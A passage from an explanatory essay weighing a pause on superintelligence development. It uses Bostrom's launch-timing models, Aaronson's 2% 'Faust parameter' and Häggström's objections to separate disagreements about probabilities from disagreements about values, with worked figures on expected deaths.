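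Bostrom's models also favour using test results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one of his scenarios, repeated safety tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, the tests shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years at a slightly higher risk, because people can stop waiting when a system keeps passing. He warns that tests are valuable only if decision-makers act on the results.

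Waiting does not produce information by itself. Astronomers learned whether an asteroid would hit Earth because they kept observing it. A ban that also stopped research on advanced AI, as MIRI's proposed treaty would in part, might leave people knowing little more than when it began. This is a good reason to keep funding safety research during any pause.

### Who may take the risk?

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

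Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that this was a threshold, though some readers had taken it for a forecast. He separately estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would help to save humanity. He also thought other dangers had already made a catastrophe this century much more likely than 2%.

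With 8.3 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 166 million expected deaths. Aaronson's 2% limit is also more than 6,000 times higher than one reported for the first nuclear test in 1945. Before that test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

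A threshold also has to say what it covers. Häggström points out that if 2% is acceptable for one new model, companies may apply it to the next model too. If each release were a separate danger, the chance of disaster after 35 of them would be

1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 51%

The real total would probably be lower, because surviving one release is some evidence that similar models are safe. But the example is a good reason to set a limit for the whole enterprise instead of for each product.

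Aaronson can choose what risk to take with his own life, but a superintelligence would also endanger other people. Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, except that the driver asks the passengers first. In medicine, patients can refuse a treatment, but giving everyone on Earth a veto would stop nearly every large project. Häggström therefore wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

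A ban would also impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it, including patients who would die waiting for a cure. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence early than healthy young people, who would lose less by waiting. Half the world's population is younger than about 31, so a majority vote might favour the young over the old. A vote would therefore not resolve the conflict, though that does not justify leaving the decision to a few companies.

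### Probabilities or values?

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about probabilities or values is to ask whether it would remain if both people accepted the same probabilities. Häggström thinks the present risk is well above 10%. If Aaronson came to believe that, the risk would exceed his own 2% limit and he would have to favour stopping, so the two disagree mainly about probabilities. Häggström's dispute with Bostrom is mainly about values. In Bostrom's model, an immediate launch can be the best choice even at a 50% risk, and Häggström would reject that choice even if the 50% estimate were accurate.

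| Question | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| How likely is extinction, and how much would a ban reduce it? | Probabilities |
| How many deaths would future AI prevent? | Probabilities |
| Do people who may never be born count? | Values |
| How much are wealth or centuries of extra life worth? | Mostly values |
| May a majority accept a risk for everyone? | Values |

Suppose two people agree that a ten-year delay would lead to 100 million deaths and cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The first counts only people now alive and opposes the delay, because it would save 83 million expected lives, slightly fewer than would be lost. The second also counts one future generation of the same size, which doubles the expected lives saved to 166 million, and so supports the delay. More evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement, but it could settle one between two people who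 count only the living, if one expects the delay to cut the risk by half a point and the other by five.

Values matter less when the risk is very low or very high. If the risk is 0.001%, a perfect ban would save at most 83,000 expected lives among people now alive, so only someone who gave enormous weight to future generations could support a ban that led to 10 million deaths. If the risk is 50% and a ban would remove most of it, someone would need an assumption like Bostrom's, that success would let people live for 1,400 years, to oppose the ban.
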